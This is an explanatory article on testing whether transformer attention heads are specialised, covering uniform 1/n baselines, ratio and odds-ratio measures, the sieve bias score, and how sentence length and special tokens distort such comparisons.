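# Uniform-attention baselines for finding specialised attention heads: thresholds and pitfalls in sentence-level analysis

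## Attention heads and the claim that one is specialised

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of small pieces. For each piece, an attention head computes weights, which add up to one, over the pieces it can draw on. These weights determine how much each of them contributes to the model's next internal representation of that piece. Models contain many heads. The base version of BERT, an influential language model from 2018, has 144, with 12 in each of its 12 layers.

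Attention heads differ in where they put their weight. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, noted that individual heads "learn to perform different tasks". Researchers have since described many heads as specialised, for example for direct objects or negation. These descriptions often rest on a single number, the average weight that the head puts on the tokens in question. This number is commonly compared with 1/n, the weight each of n tokens would get if the head spread its attention evenly. The comparison is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because "specialised" can mean at least three different things.

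### From tokens to weights

A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and splits words outside it into smaller pieces. It also adds special tokens, which don't stand for any word, with one at the start of every input and one at the end of each text.

For example, the sentence "The lawyer did not sign the contract ." has 8 tokens, counting the full stop, or 10 with start and end markers. If the feature under study is negation, the sentence has one feature token, "not".

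A head works on pairs of tokens. The token that is reading is the query token, and a token that it reads from is a key token. Every token plays both parts, and a token can also read from itself. ("Read" and "attend" are the field's shorthand for a calculation.) The head first multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It then scores each pair by taking the dot product of one token's query vector and the other's key vector, and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues the whole operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V, where Q, K and V stack the query, key and value vectors of all tokens. For a single query token i and key token j it comes to this:

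weight from i to j = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_in)], with s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k

Here d_k is the number of entries in a key vector, which was 64 in the original model. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing as d_k increases. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, very large scores could otherwise put nearly all the weight on one token early in training.

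Suppose a query token has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three key tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Exponentials are always positive, and the head divides each one by their sum, so a query token's weights are all positive and add up to one. In a grid of the weights with a row for each query token, every row therefore sums to one. The columns don't have to sum to one, because all ten query tokens may put most of their weight on the same key token.

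A weight is therefore a share, so the weight on "not" can rise only if the weight on some other token falls. This can happen merely because another token's score fell. The following made-up row shows one head's weights with "sign" as the query token.

| Key token | start marker | The | lawyer | did | not | sign | the | contract | . | end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from "sign" | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

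"Not" gets 0.45, three times as much as the end marker, so its score was higher by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The head's output for "sign" is the weighted sum of the value vectors, with 0.45 times the vector for "not", 0.15 times the vector for the end marker, and so on through the row. A token with a large weight may still contribute little if its value vector is small. This tends to happen with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of weight but contribute little information.

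### Encoder and causal models

The row has ten entries because it comes from an encoder model. In an encoder such as BERT, every token attends to the whole input, and the model learns by predicting words hidden during training. In a causal model such as GPT, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which suits a model that generates text by predicting the next token. Vaswani and colleagues implemented this restriction, called the causal mask, by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get no weight and the remaining weights still sum to one.

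In a causal model, "sign" can attend to only six tokens: the start marker, "The", "lawyer", "did", "not" and itself. Uniform attention would give each of them more than a tenth of the weight. "Not" cannot attend to "sign", so a head that links the negation to the verb has to do so with the verb as the query token.

Most research now concerns causal models, but encoders are still widely used for classifying and retrieving text. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) report in *Seq vs Seq* that BERT's base version alone had 90 million downloads in March 2025. They trained pairs of encoder and causal models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data and with the same recipe, so the models in each pair differ only in attention pattern and training objective. Such pairs would allow a fairly clean test of whether a finding about heads in one kind of model holds in the other. Much of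 the older literature on heads is about encoders, and its findings may not hold in causal models.

### One score per sentence

In a sentence-level analysis, the researcher collects sentences that contain the feature and feeds them to the model one at a time, without surrounding text. For each sentence, a head's score is the attention weight from the query token to the feature tokens. Its overall score is the average across all the sentences. If the head in the table put 0.45 on "not" in the first sentence, and 0.30 and 0.15 on the negation in two others, its overall score would be 0.30.

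Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, applied this procedure to ambiguous nouns. In "She liked the marinated lamb", "marinated" shows that the lamb is food, so they measured the attention weight from "lamb" to "marinated", and did the same for hundreds of similar sentences. They used models from Pythia, a family of causal models with published training checkpoints. In the smallest, with 14 million parameters, the top head's average score was 0.76, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean of that model's heads.

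Such a score depends on choices that are easy to overlook, such as how to handle a word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, summed the weights on the parts, so the weights across all words still total one. Rivière and Trott averaged the weights on the parts instead. If a negation word were split into two tokens with weights of 0.30 and 0.15, summing would give it a score of 0.45 and averaging would give 0.225.

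Studies also differ in which query tokens they count and whether they keep the heads separate. Zaitova, Hirak and colleagues (2025), in *Attention on Multiword Expressions*, studied attention to idioms, such as "spill the beans", and to microsyntactic units, which are fixed phrases such as "all the same" that fit no standard grammatical category. They used 24-layer BERT-type models for six languages and aimed for 227 idioms in context per language. For each context sentence, they averaged the attention from all the other tokens to the expression, before and after fine-tuning the models on particular tasks. Fine-tuning on tasks that depend on meaning tended to spread attention to idioms more evenly across the layers, while fine-tuning on grammatical tasks raised attention to microsyntactic units in the lower layers.

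Zaitova and colleagues averaged over all the heads in each layer, so their results describe layers and can hide a specialised head. Suppose one of the 16 heads in a layer of the large English BERT put 0.80 of its attention on an idiom and the other 15 put 0.05 on it. The layer's average would be about 0.10, which would not reveal the one specialised head. They also describe no correction for sentence length, although an idiom gets a larger share in a short sentence than in a long one even if attention is perfectly even.

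Averaging a head's scores over sentences can also be misleading. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, found that a BERT head's scores can vary so much between inputs, and be so skewed, that a few outliers raise the mean above the threshold. In such cases, a statistical test on the same scores does not confirm the role suggested by the mean.

### The types reported in 2019

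Most of the standard types of specialised head come from two 2019 studies of encoders, one of BERT by Clark and colleagues and one of translation models by Voita, Talbot and colleagues, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. A positional head attends to a fixed relative position, such as the previous token, and Voita and colleagues required its largest weight to fall there at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head attends to a word's partner in some grammatical relation. One BERT head linked direct objects to their verbs in 86.8% of cases, compared with 40.0% for always guessing the best fixed distance. A rare-word head, found in the first layer of each translation model, attends to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. A delimiter head attends to the markers that separate or close texts, and in layers 6 to 10 of BERT more than half of all attention went to such a marker.

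Pande and colleagues pointed out that a single head can be of several types, partly because grammatically related words are often neighbours. This overlap is harmless in a catalogue of heads, but it makes it harder to explain why a head attends where it does.

### Three meanings of "specialised"

Someone who calls a head specialised for negation may mean any of the following:

- The head attends to negation tokens often.
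- The head attends to them because they express negation, and not because of something that happens to go with it.
- The model uses the head to process negation.

The claim that a head often attends to "not" concerns only its weights, and it is the one claim of the three that a comparison with 1/n directly addresses. In the table, "not" gets a weight of 0.45, whereas uniform attention over ten tokens would give it 0.10. If the head's average over many sentences shows a similar gap, the head does favour "not", whatever the reason.

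A positional head that attends to the previous token, regardless of its meaning, could produce exactly the same row, because "not" stands directly before "sign". In a sentence without negation, such a head would put its 0.45 on whatever word came before the verb. Rivière and Trott had this problem with "marinated lamb", since their sentences always placed the clue right before the noun. They therefore tried sentences that put other words between the clue and the noun, or that used a verb as the clue. In these sentences, the candidate heads of the 14-million-parameter model attended to the clue much less reliably, while several heads in a 410-million-parameter model kept attending to it.

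Even a head that scores far above the baseline may not be specialised in the way the score suggests. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) searched GPT-2, a causal model, for heads that detect repeated words. One head put an average weight of 0.277 on a word's earlier occurrence, 51 times what it put on a random earlier position when the word was new. Balogh then fixed the input length at 200 tokens and tested the head with words that had not occurred before. It reacted to all of them, whether the preceding text contained 5 different tokens or 180. Balogh therefore removed it from the list of repetition detectors, because it attends to earlier text of any kind. The head had passed a stricter comparison than 1/n, since the factor of 51 was measured against its own behaviour on matched sentences.

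Attention weights alone cannot show whether the model uses a head. Clark and colleagues said they wanted to find out what BERT had learned, not to explain its predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews how researchers moved from looking at attention patterns to intervening on heads, partly because experiments had shown that very different attention patterns could lead to the same predictions.

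Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. They removed the specialised heads last. This is good evidence that the model relies on those heads to translate, but weaker evidence that it relies on its direct-object head for direct objects in particular, because a drop in overall quality does not show which aspect of the translation got worse.

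*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) ranks the possible claims from weakest to strongest: correlation and decodability, an effect of intervening, a specific causal contribution, and a mechanistic role. Decodability means that the information is present in the model's internal state, whether or not anything uses it. An attention score by itself supports only a claim at the lowest level. Huang's experiments on GPT-2 reached the third level. Disabling any one of five selected heads hurt a word-copying task far more, on average, than disabling a random head did. The evidence that the damage was specific to copying was only suggestive at first, and it weakened in a larger rerun.

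Recent evidence shows that models use attention to process negation, though it mostly concerns whole layers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested causal language models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal state at a phrase whether that phrase was negated. Attention in the middle layers then carried this information to the end of the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues blocked that attention around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply. By that depth, the model's internal state at "amphibian" already includes the negation. A head in those layers could therefore be essential for processing negation while attending to "amphibian", or to "sign" in the sentence about the lawyer, and putting almost no weight on "not".

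## Why attention is compared with 1/n

There are two ways to derive 1/n. The first assumes that a head gives every token equal weight, while the second holds for any head, however uneven its weights. What we can conclude from a score above 1/n depends on which derivation we use.

### A head with no preference

Suppose a query token has the same score for all n key tokens. The softmax then divides each of n equal exponentials by their sum, so each key token gets a weight of 1/n, whatever the common score is. For the sentence about the lawyer, counting its two markers, 1/n is 0.10. In a causal model, n includes only the tokens that the query token can attend to, so the baseline for "sign" is 1/6, about 0.17.

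An untrained head usually spreads its attention almost evenly. Before training, a model's matrices contain small random numbers. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that the dot products of queries and keys then centre on zero and vary little, so the softmax returns nearly equal weights. If two scores differ by 0.1, for example, the weights differ by about 10%. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) uses the same approximation for causal models, in which the token at position i gives a weight of 1/i to itself and to each earlier token. On this reading, a trained head acquired its departure from 1/n during training.

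The approximation holds only if the random numbers are small enough. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, worked out the theory for very long inputs and found a critical scale for the query and key matrices. Untrained attention is approximately uniform below this scale, but above it each query token puts most of its weight on a few random tokens. A 60-layer BERT model that started in this concentrated state failed to learn, so the models in use presumably started below the critical scale.

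The 1/n baseline applies to the attention weights of one head, not to a token's influence on the model's output. According to Chowdhury, uniform attention in every head gives all tokens equal influence on the output only if the model has a single layer. With more layers, early tokens gain influence because their information can reach the end of the text by many more routes, and the last token gains influence because residual connections carry its vector past the attention heads unchanged. Tokens in the middle have the least influence, and an untrained 24-layer model showed this pattern.

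### A token picked at random

The second derivation needs no assumption about the head, only the fact that a query token's weights sum to one. If someone picks one of the n tokens at random, its expected weight is

(1/n) · w₁ + (1/n) · w₂ + … + (1/n) · wₙ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n = 1/n

The made-up weights for "sign" in the previous section are far from even, with 0.45 on "not" and 0.02 on each "the", but their mean is still 0.10. A head that puts all its weight on a single token has the same mean.

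Heads differ in how widely their weights scatter around this mean. With even attention, every draw gives 0.10. With all the weight on one token, a draw gives 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, which for ten tokens means a standard deviation of 0.30. In general:

variance = (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) / n − 1/n²

Giorlandino and Goldt call the sum of squares in this formula the inverse participation ratio and use it to measure how concentrated attention is. For the weights from "sign", the sum is 0.25, the same as for a head that divides its attention evenly among four tokens, and the standard deviation is 0.12. Only "not" and the end marker have weights above the mean. The median weight is 0.055, so a typical token in this row gets about half the baseline.

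A high score in a single sentence is therefore weak evidence. If each of BERT's 144 heads put all its weight on one randomly chosen token, about 14 would choose "not" in the ten-token sentence. Each would give it ten times the baseline weight without tracking negation. Over 100 sentences of this length, a head's average weight on "not" would be close to 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't rule out heads that attend to "not" for a systematic reason other than negation.

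A head can give individual words far more than 1/n of its attention even when it is not very selective. Clark and colleagues describe some heads in BERT's lower layers as attending very broadly, typically with no more than 10% of their weight on any one word. Most of the inputs had 128 tokens, so 1/n was about 0.008, and a word with 10% of the weight got nearly 13 times that.

Simulation can show what attention scores chance would produce. Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, compared models trained on proteins, where amino acids take the place of words, with copies whose attention weights they had randomly shuffled. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for heads that continue a repeated pattern and also scored attention to random positions, with 500 draws per model. In all five models, the 99th percentile of these random scores was below 2, on a scale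 where uniform attention scores about 1.

### Several feature tokens

If k of the n tokens in a sentence have a feature, each has an expected attention weight of 1/n, so together they should get k/n. This holds if the head spreads its attention evenly or if the k tokens are picked at random.

Clark and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind for [SEP], the marker that closes each text. Their inputs consisted of two paragraphs from Wikipedia, so [SEP] occurred twice in a segment that was usually 128 tokens long. Uniform attention would usually give it a share of about 2/128, or 1.6%. The observed share was more than half in layers 6 to 10, at least 32 times as large. They gave the uniform figure as context rather than as a formal test, which a gap this large hardly needs. They interpreted the result as heads attending to [SEP] when their function does not apply.

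Vig and colleagues called the same quantity the background frequency, meaning the share of positions that have the property under study. They counted only attention weights above 0.3 and measured the share that pointed to such positions. In one head, 64% pointed to sites of post-translational modification, where a protein is chemically changed after the cell has built it. These sites make up 0.8% of positions, so the head's share was 80 times the background frequency.

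### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Three common measures express how far a head's attention to the feature tokens (a) is from k/n. The table applies them to the weights from "sign", first with "not" as the only feature token and then with "did" also counted as part of the negation, which makes k = 2 and a = 0.51.

| Measure | Formula | "not" | "did not" | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
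| Difference from uniform | a − k/n | 0.35 | 0.31 | 1 − k/n |
| Ratio to uniform | a / (k/n) | 4.5 | 2.55 | n/k |
| Odds ratio | [a / (1 − a)] / [k / (n − k)] | 7.4 | 4.2 | none |

The difference measures how much of the head's total attention lies above or below the baseline. It can look small when a feature is rare. For example, a rise from 0.008 to 0.08 is a difference of only about 0.07, but a tenfold increase. The ratio shows that increase and is the most common of the three. *EWAM*, a 2026 paper on a model for controlling robots, calls the ratio "attention enrichment".

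The odds ratio compares the feature tokens with the rest of the sentence. The odds of attention falling on "not" are 0.45 to 0.55, or 0.82. Under even attention they would be 0.10 to 0.90, or 0.11, so the ratio is 7.4. Dividing the mean weight on the feature tokens (0.45) by the mean weight on all the others (0.061) gives the same number.

The ratio to uniform always lies between 1 and the odds ratio, because its denominator, the mean over all tokens, includes the feature tokens themselves. In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) calculated both ratios for models that take images, video or sound along with text, treating the text tokens as the group of interest. In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on questions about images, the ratio to uniform was 14.24 and the odds ratio was 33.10. The image tokens still got 54.4% of the attention, because there were so many more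 of them. Some of the paper's other pairs are puzzling. For the first two layers of another model, Kimi-VL, the ratio to uniform (3.91) is higher than the odds ratio (2.27), which the definitions rule out for any single input. Either the averaging affected the two measures differently or one of the figures is wrong.

The measure a study reports may differ from the one it defines, so it is worth checking. Xu defines a head's selectivity as its attention to the target positions divided by 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens in the input and k is the number of targets. With 256 tokens and one target, selectivity cannot exceed 255, but Xu reports 27,776 for a head that attends to the previous token in inputs of that length. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu divides by the attention the head actually gave to other positions, which yields an odds ratio. If 27,776 is such a ratio, the head put about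 99.1% of its attention on the previous token.

### The sieve bias score

Pande and colleagues turned the ratio to uniform attention into a general score for BERT heads. They wanted one measure for every role, because earlier studies had used a different measure for each role. Voita and colleagues, for instance, applied their 90% rule only to positional heads and judged syntactic heads by how far they beat a simple classifier. Kovaleva and colleagues ran an image classifier on pictures of the attention weights.

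The calculation starts with a target set, which Pande and colleagues call the attention sieve: all the tokens that a head with the supposed role should attend to from a given query token. For a syntactic role, a parser finds the query token's grammatical partners. For a local role, the set might be the five tokens within two places of the query token, including itself. The next step is to take the head's mean weight on the tokens in the set, and the last is to divide it by the head's mean weight on all tokens in the input:

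sieve bias score = (attention to the set / k) / (attention to all tokens / n)

A token's attention weights sum to one, so their mean over all n tokens is 1/n. The score is the mean weight on the target set divided by this uniform value, which is 0.10 here because n = 10. When the target set for "sign" is just "not", the score is 0.45 / 0.10 = 4.5. For the local role, the target set is "did", "not", "sign", "the" and "contract". Their weights total 0.67, with a mean of 0.134, so the score is 0.134 / 0.10 = 1.34.

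Pande and colleagues reason that a randomly initialised head attends about equally to all tokens, and so scores about 1 for every role, and that training then raises its score for some roles. Given the work on untrained models described above, this is a fair expectation if the initial weights are small. If they are large, an untrained head could score well above or below 1 in a particular sentence.

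The two scores for "sign" are hard to compare because they have different maximums. The total attention to the target set cannot exceed 1, so its mean weight cannot exceed 1/k, and dividing by 1/n gives a maximum score of n/k. This is 10 for "not" but only 2 for the local set, so even a head that put all its weight on those five tokens could not reach the threshold of 3 that Pande and colleagues use. Dividing each score by its maximum gives the total attention to the set, which is 0.45 for "not" and 0.67 for the local tokens, so the local set receives more of the weight despite its lower score.

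When many tokens are relevant, even a perfectly selective head can have a low ratio of attention to 1/n. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) describes a small model that had to pick out the tokens whose tag matched the query's. The context had 5,000 tokens, about half of them matching, so uniform attention would give each token a weight of 0.0002. Two of the model's four heads put practically all their weight on the matching tokens, but this can raise the average weight there only to about 0.0004. The highest possible ratio was therefore about 2, whereas the odds ratio has no upper limit.

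The maximum enrichment also differs between groups of different sizes within the same input. The inputs in *EWAM* (2026) had between 560 and 586 tokens, of which 240 represented future video frames and 21 represented the robot's actions. Enrichment could therefore reach about 27 for the action tokens but only about 2.4 for the frame tokens.

The score is also easy to misread. Pande and colleagues explain their threshold by saying that tokens in the sieve get three times the attention of tokens outside it. But the score compares the sieve with all tokens, including those in the sieve. Take a set of 5 tokens in an input of 20. Even attention would give the set 0.25, so a score of 3 means that it gets 0.75, or 0.15 per token. The other 15 tokens share the remaining 0.25, which is about 0.017 each. A token in the set thus gets nine times as much as one outside it, on average. In general, a score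 of r corresponds to an odds ratio of

r(n − k) / (n − rk)

(In this example the set's total attention, 0.75, happens to be three times the total outside it. That is a coincidence: with 40 tokens instead of 20, a score of 3 would mean 0.375 inside and 0.625 outside.)

The error hardly matters for small sets of target tokens in long inputs. With one target token among 128, a score of 3 corresponds to an odds ratio of 3.05. In a blog post about the same work, Pande and colleagues correctly describe a score of 5 as five times the uniform attention.

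### What the baseline assumes

The comparison with 1/n is popular because it needs only the attention weights and two counts. A researcher can calculate it for every head in a model with very little computation, and anyone with the same weights can check the result. It also puts features with different numbers of tokens on a common scale, although their ceilings differ. Its main advantage is that it needs no labelled comparison tokens. To compare "not" with similar words, a researcher would have to decide which words count as similar and in what respects, then find them in every sentence.

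The baseline avoids these decisions by assuming that tokens are interchangeable apart from the feature. The second derivation is valid for a token picked at random, but "not" isn't picked at random. It usually comes directly before the verb, it is a common word, and it is neither a punctuation mark nor a special token. If any of these properties affects a head's weights, k/n is the wrong expectation for that head, even if negation itself has no effect on its weights.

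The error can go in either direction. The previous-token head described earlier scores 4.5 for negation in the running sentence. Another head might always put 0.60 of its attention on the start and end markers, leaving 0.40 for the other eight tokens, an average of 0.05 each. If "not" gets 0.10, its ratio to uniform is 1, even though it has more than twice the average weight of the other seven, which might well reflect a preference for negation.

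The shuffled models of Vig and colleagues depend on the same assumption, because shuffling breaks the link between a weight and the token's position as well as the link to the property under study. They excluded attention to the special tokens, which deals with one known difference between tokens. A larger sample does not correct for the others, because it makes the head's average more precise without making the baseline more accurate.

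## How sentence length changes the baseline

The uniform baseline for one feature token in a sentence of n tokens is 1/n, so it halves when the sentence doubles in length. An attention weight of 0.2 equals the baseline in a five-token sentence but is eight times the baseline in a forty-token sentence. Sentences in ordinary text vary at least that much in length, and a comparison that ignores this can make a head with no preference look specialised.

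### Fixed cut-offs

The simplest rule for picking out specialised heads is a fixed cut-off, such as an average weight above 0.2. Its strictness depends on the sentence:

| Tokens in the sentence (n) | Uniform baseline (1/n) | 0.2 as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 8 |

With a cut-off of 0.2, a head that spreads its attention evenly over a four-token sentence exceeds the cut-off, because each token receives 0.25, whereas in a forty-token sentence a head must give the feature token more than eight times its even share of 0.025. Counting more feature tokens makes the problem worse. If "did" and "not" both count in a five-token sentence, their combined baseline is 0.4, twice the cut-off.

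### Averaging over sentences of different lengths

Dividing by the baseline removes this problem only if each sentence's weight is divided by that sentence's own baseline before averaging. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over every token in two sentences, one of 5 tokens and one of 40. The word "not" gets a weight of 0.2 in the first and 0.025 in the second, an average of 0.1125. The average length is 22.5 tokens, which gives a baseline of 1/22.5, or 0.044. Dividing the average weight by this baseline gives a ratio of 2.5, even though the head attends to all tokens equally.

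The error arises because the average of 1/n is larger than 1 divided by the average n, unless all sentences have the same length. The error shrinks as the lengths become more similar. For sentences of 10 and 20 tokens, a head that attends evenly averages 0.075 against a supposed baseline of 0.067, so the ratio is 1.125.

Dividing each sentence's attention score by that sentence's baseline before averaging fixes this. The even head then scores 0.2/0.2 = 1 and 0.025/0.025 = 1, so its average is 1, as it should be. If the number of feature tokens also varies, the baseline must be calculated separately for each sentence as k/n, where k is the number of feature tokens and n is the total number of tokens.

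Another option is to divide the average weight by the average baseline. This also gives 1 for an even head (0.1125/0.1125), but it gives short sentences more influence. If a head has twice the baseline weight in the short sentence and exactly the baseline weight in the long one, its average ratio is 1.5, but dividing the averages gives 0.2125/0.1125, or about 1.9. If the head has twice the baseline weight in the long sentence instead, the average ratio is still 1.5, but dividing the averages gives about 1.1.

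Averaging the ratios can also let a few long sentences dominate the result, because long sentences produce more extreme values. If a head puts all its weight on one random token, its ratio in a 40-token sentence is usually 0 but occasionally 40, with a standard deviation of 6.2, compared with 2 in a five-token sentence. It helps to report the median as well or to show results separately for short and long sentences.

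### The same preference gives different ratios

Even a ratio calculated correctly within each sentence depends on length. Suppose that, before normalisation, a head favours "not" over every other token by a factor of 10. Its score for "not" is then higher by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. With n tokens in the sentence, the weight on "not" is

10 / (10 + n − 1)

because the other n − 1 tokens each contribute 1 to the sum. The table shows how the common measures respond as the sentence gets longer and the preference stays the same.

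| n | Weight on "not" | Difference from uniform | Ratio to uniform | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 128 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 9.3 | 10 |

As sentences get longer, the attention weight on "not" and its difference from the uniform baseline both fall, which makes the head seem less specialised for negation. The ratio of the weight to the baseline rises, which suggests the opposite. This ratio approaches 10 in very long inputs but stays well below that in short sentences, because the weight on "not" makes up much of the average in the denominator.

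Suppose a head favours "not" by a factor of 10 over each other token in a sentence of n tokens. The odds of attention falling on "not" are then 10 to n − 1, compared with 1 to n − 1 under uniform attention. The odds ratio is 10 whatever the sentence length, because n − 1 cancels out. It is also 10 when there are k feature tokens, each favoured by a factor of 10.

If the threshold for the ratio of a head's attention to the uniform baseline is fixed, the head needs a stronger preference to reach it in a short sentence than in a long one. To reach a ratio of 3, a head must give "not" 6 times the attention it gives each other token in a five-token sentence, 3.9 times in a ten-token sentence and 3.2 times in a forty-token sentence. In a sentence of three tokens or fewer, the head cannot reach a ratio of 3, however strongly it favours "not".

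### Whether the preference itself changes

The odds ratio is independent of length only if the head's preference is. That is an empirical matter, and heads differ.

Some heads give a token the same share of attention at any sentence length. The previous-token head described earlier, for example, gives "not" a weight of 0.45 whether the sentence has 5 tokens or 40. Between those lengths, the weight's ratio to uniform rises from 2.25 to 18 and its odds ratio rises from 3.3 to 32, so the raw weight is the stable measure for this head. Plotting both the weight and the odds ratio against sentence length shows which is more stable for a given head.

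Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, studied what happens to attention in general as inputs get longer. They first proved a limit. If all of a head's scores lie between −a and a, then every weight satisfies

e^(−2a) / n ≤ weight ≤ e^(2a) / n

Every weight must therefore shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n. Multiplying through by n shows that the ratio to uniform never exceeds e^(2a), however long the input. If the scores span a range of 2.3, the limit is about 10, which the ratio in the table approaches.

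Mudarisov and colleagues conclude that attention loses its ability to highlight important tokens in long inputs. This is true of a head's output. At 128 tokens, the head in the table takes 93% of its output from tokens other than "not", even though it still favours "not" tenfold. But their proof also holds for a head with a constant odds ratio, so it does not show that the preference weakens.

They also tested the smallest GPT-2 model on passages of 32 to 1,024 tokens from *War and Peace*. For each head, they took the N tokens with the largest attention weights and measured how far the weighted sum of these tokens' vectors lay from the vectors of the remaining tokens, each scaled by its own weight. They compared this distance with the one expected for N random tokens. The two became statistically indistinguishable once N reached about 6% of the input, or roughly 60 tokens out of 1,024. By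 this measure, attention separates only a small fraction of the input from the rest.

This supports the view that selectivity is limited, but it provides little evidence about a head for negation. The test covered the tokens with the largest weights, regardless of their features, and even the shortest passage was longer than many sentences.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *AdaRoPE* that heads respond differently to length. They calculated the effective number of tokens a head attends to, which is 1 divided by the sum of squared weights described earlier. For the weights from "sign", this number is 4. In Llama-3-8B, a causal model, the effective number for one head in the first layer was in the hundreds and grew roughly in proportion to input length. For a head in layer 29, it stayed between 1 and 2 at every length tested.

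A constant tenfold preference would not produce the second pattern, because it gives an effective number of 1.9 in a 5-token sentence but 17 in a 40-token one. To keep the weight on "not" at 0.71 in the longer sentence, the head would have to favour it by a factor of almost 98. A head that stays focused at every length must therefore have a preference that is either extremely strong even in short sentences or grows with sentence length.

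In some models, the preference grows with sentence length by design. Wang and colleagues describe earlier methods that multiply all scores by a length-dependent factor, such as the logarithm of the number of tokens (n), to stop attention from spreading too thinly over long inputs. If the score for "not" is 1 higher than the others before this step, multiplying by the natural logarithm of n makes the odds ratio equal to n, so it is 5 in a 5-token sentence and 40 in a 40-token one. Wang and colleagues' own method learns a separate factor for each head. When they use it to extend a trained model to longer inputs, the factor is constant up to the model's original maximum length, so it would not distort a comparison between single sentences.

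Length can also change how much a head's output influences the model. In *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) pointed out that an untrained head roughly averages the value vectors of all tokens. An average of n independent random vectors gets smaller as n grows, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n. The head's output is therefore about 2.8 times smaller with 40 tokens than with 5, while the query token's own vector, which bypasses the head, stays the same size. At least before training, a head with the same ratio to the uniform baseline at two lengths may not have the same influence on the model at both.

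### Measuring spread with normalised entropy

Entropy is another common measure of how widely a head spreads its attention. For weights w₁ to wₙ it is

H = −(w₁ log w₁ + w₂ log w₂ + … + wₙ log wₙ)

A head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens has an entropy of log n, which grows with sentence length, so researchers often divide a head's entropy by log n. At any length, the result is 0 if all the weight falls on one token and 1 if attention is even. The weights from "sign" have a normalised entropy of 0.78. This measure does not show which tokens receive the attention, since the value would be the same if "contract" got the 0.45 and "not" the 0.10.

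Dividing entropy by log n fixes the ends of the scale at 0 and 1, but values in between still depend on sentence length. For the head with a tenfold preference for "not", normalised entropy rises from 0.62 at 5 tokens to 0.93 at 40. For a head that always divides its attention evenly among four tokens, it falls from 0.86 to 0.38 over the same range.

This makes small changes hard to interpret when the input grows. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) had language models play ten letter-counting games in a single conversation. In each game, the model saw up to 20 letters, one per turn, and had to decide which of two target letters was more frequent. They selected the heads that attended most to the letters and measured their normalised entropy when the model gave its answer. This entropy fell from 0.630 in the first three games to 0.607 in the last three. The heads may have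 become more focused, but the normalised entropy of a head that kept attending to the same number of tokens would also fall because the conversation had become longer.

### Which tokens count towards n

Every calculation so far takes n as given, but n depends on how researchers count the tokens in a sentence. For the example sentence, the uniform baseline in an encoder is 0.125 without the start and end markers and 0.100 with them.

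Either count can be right if the weights cover the same tokens. Leaving out the markers means removing their weight and rescaling the rest to add up to one. In the row for "sign", the markers have 0.20 of the weight, so the weight on "not" becomes 0.45/0.80, or 0.56, and the ratio is 0.56/0.125 = 4.5. This equals the ratio with the markers included only because their weight happens to equal their even share. Dividing the original 0.45 by 0.125 would mix the two counts and give 3.6.

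Including or excluding the markers matters when they get a lot of attention. The head described earlier gives them 0.60 and "not" 0.10, and leaving them out raises the ratio for "not" from 1 to 2.

Special tokens can also make the odds ratio depend on sentence length. Suppose a head gives "not" 10 times as much attention as each ordinary word, and gives the start marker 20 times as much. In a five-token sentence, the marker is one of four other tokens, and the odds ratio for "not" is 1.7. In a forty-token sentence, the marker is one of 39 other tokens, and the odds ratio is 6.7, even though the head's relative weights haven't changed. Excluding the marker gives an odds ratio of 10 at both lengths.

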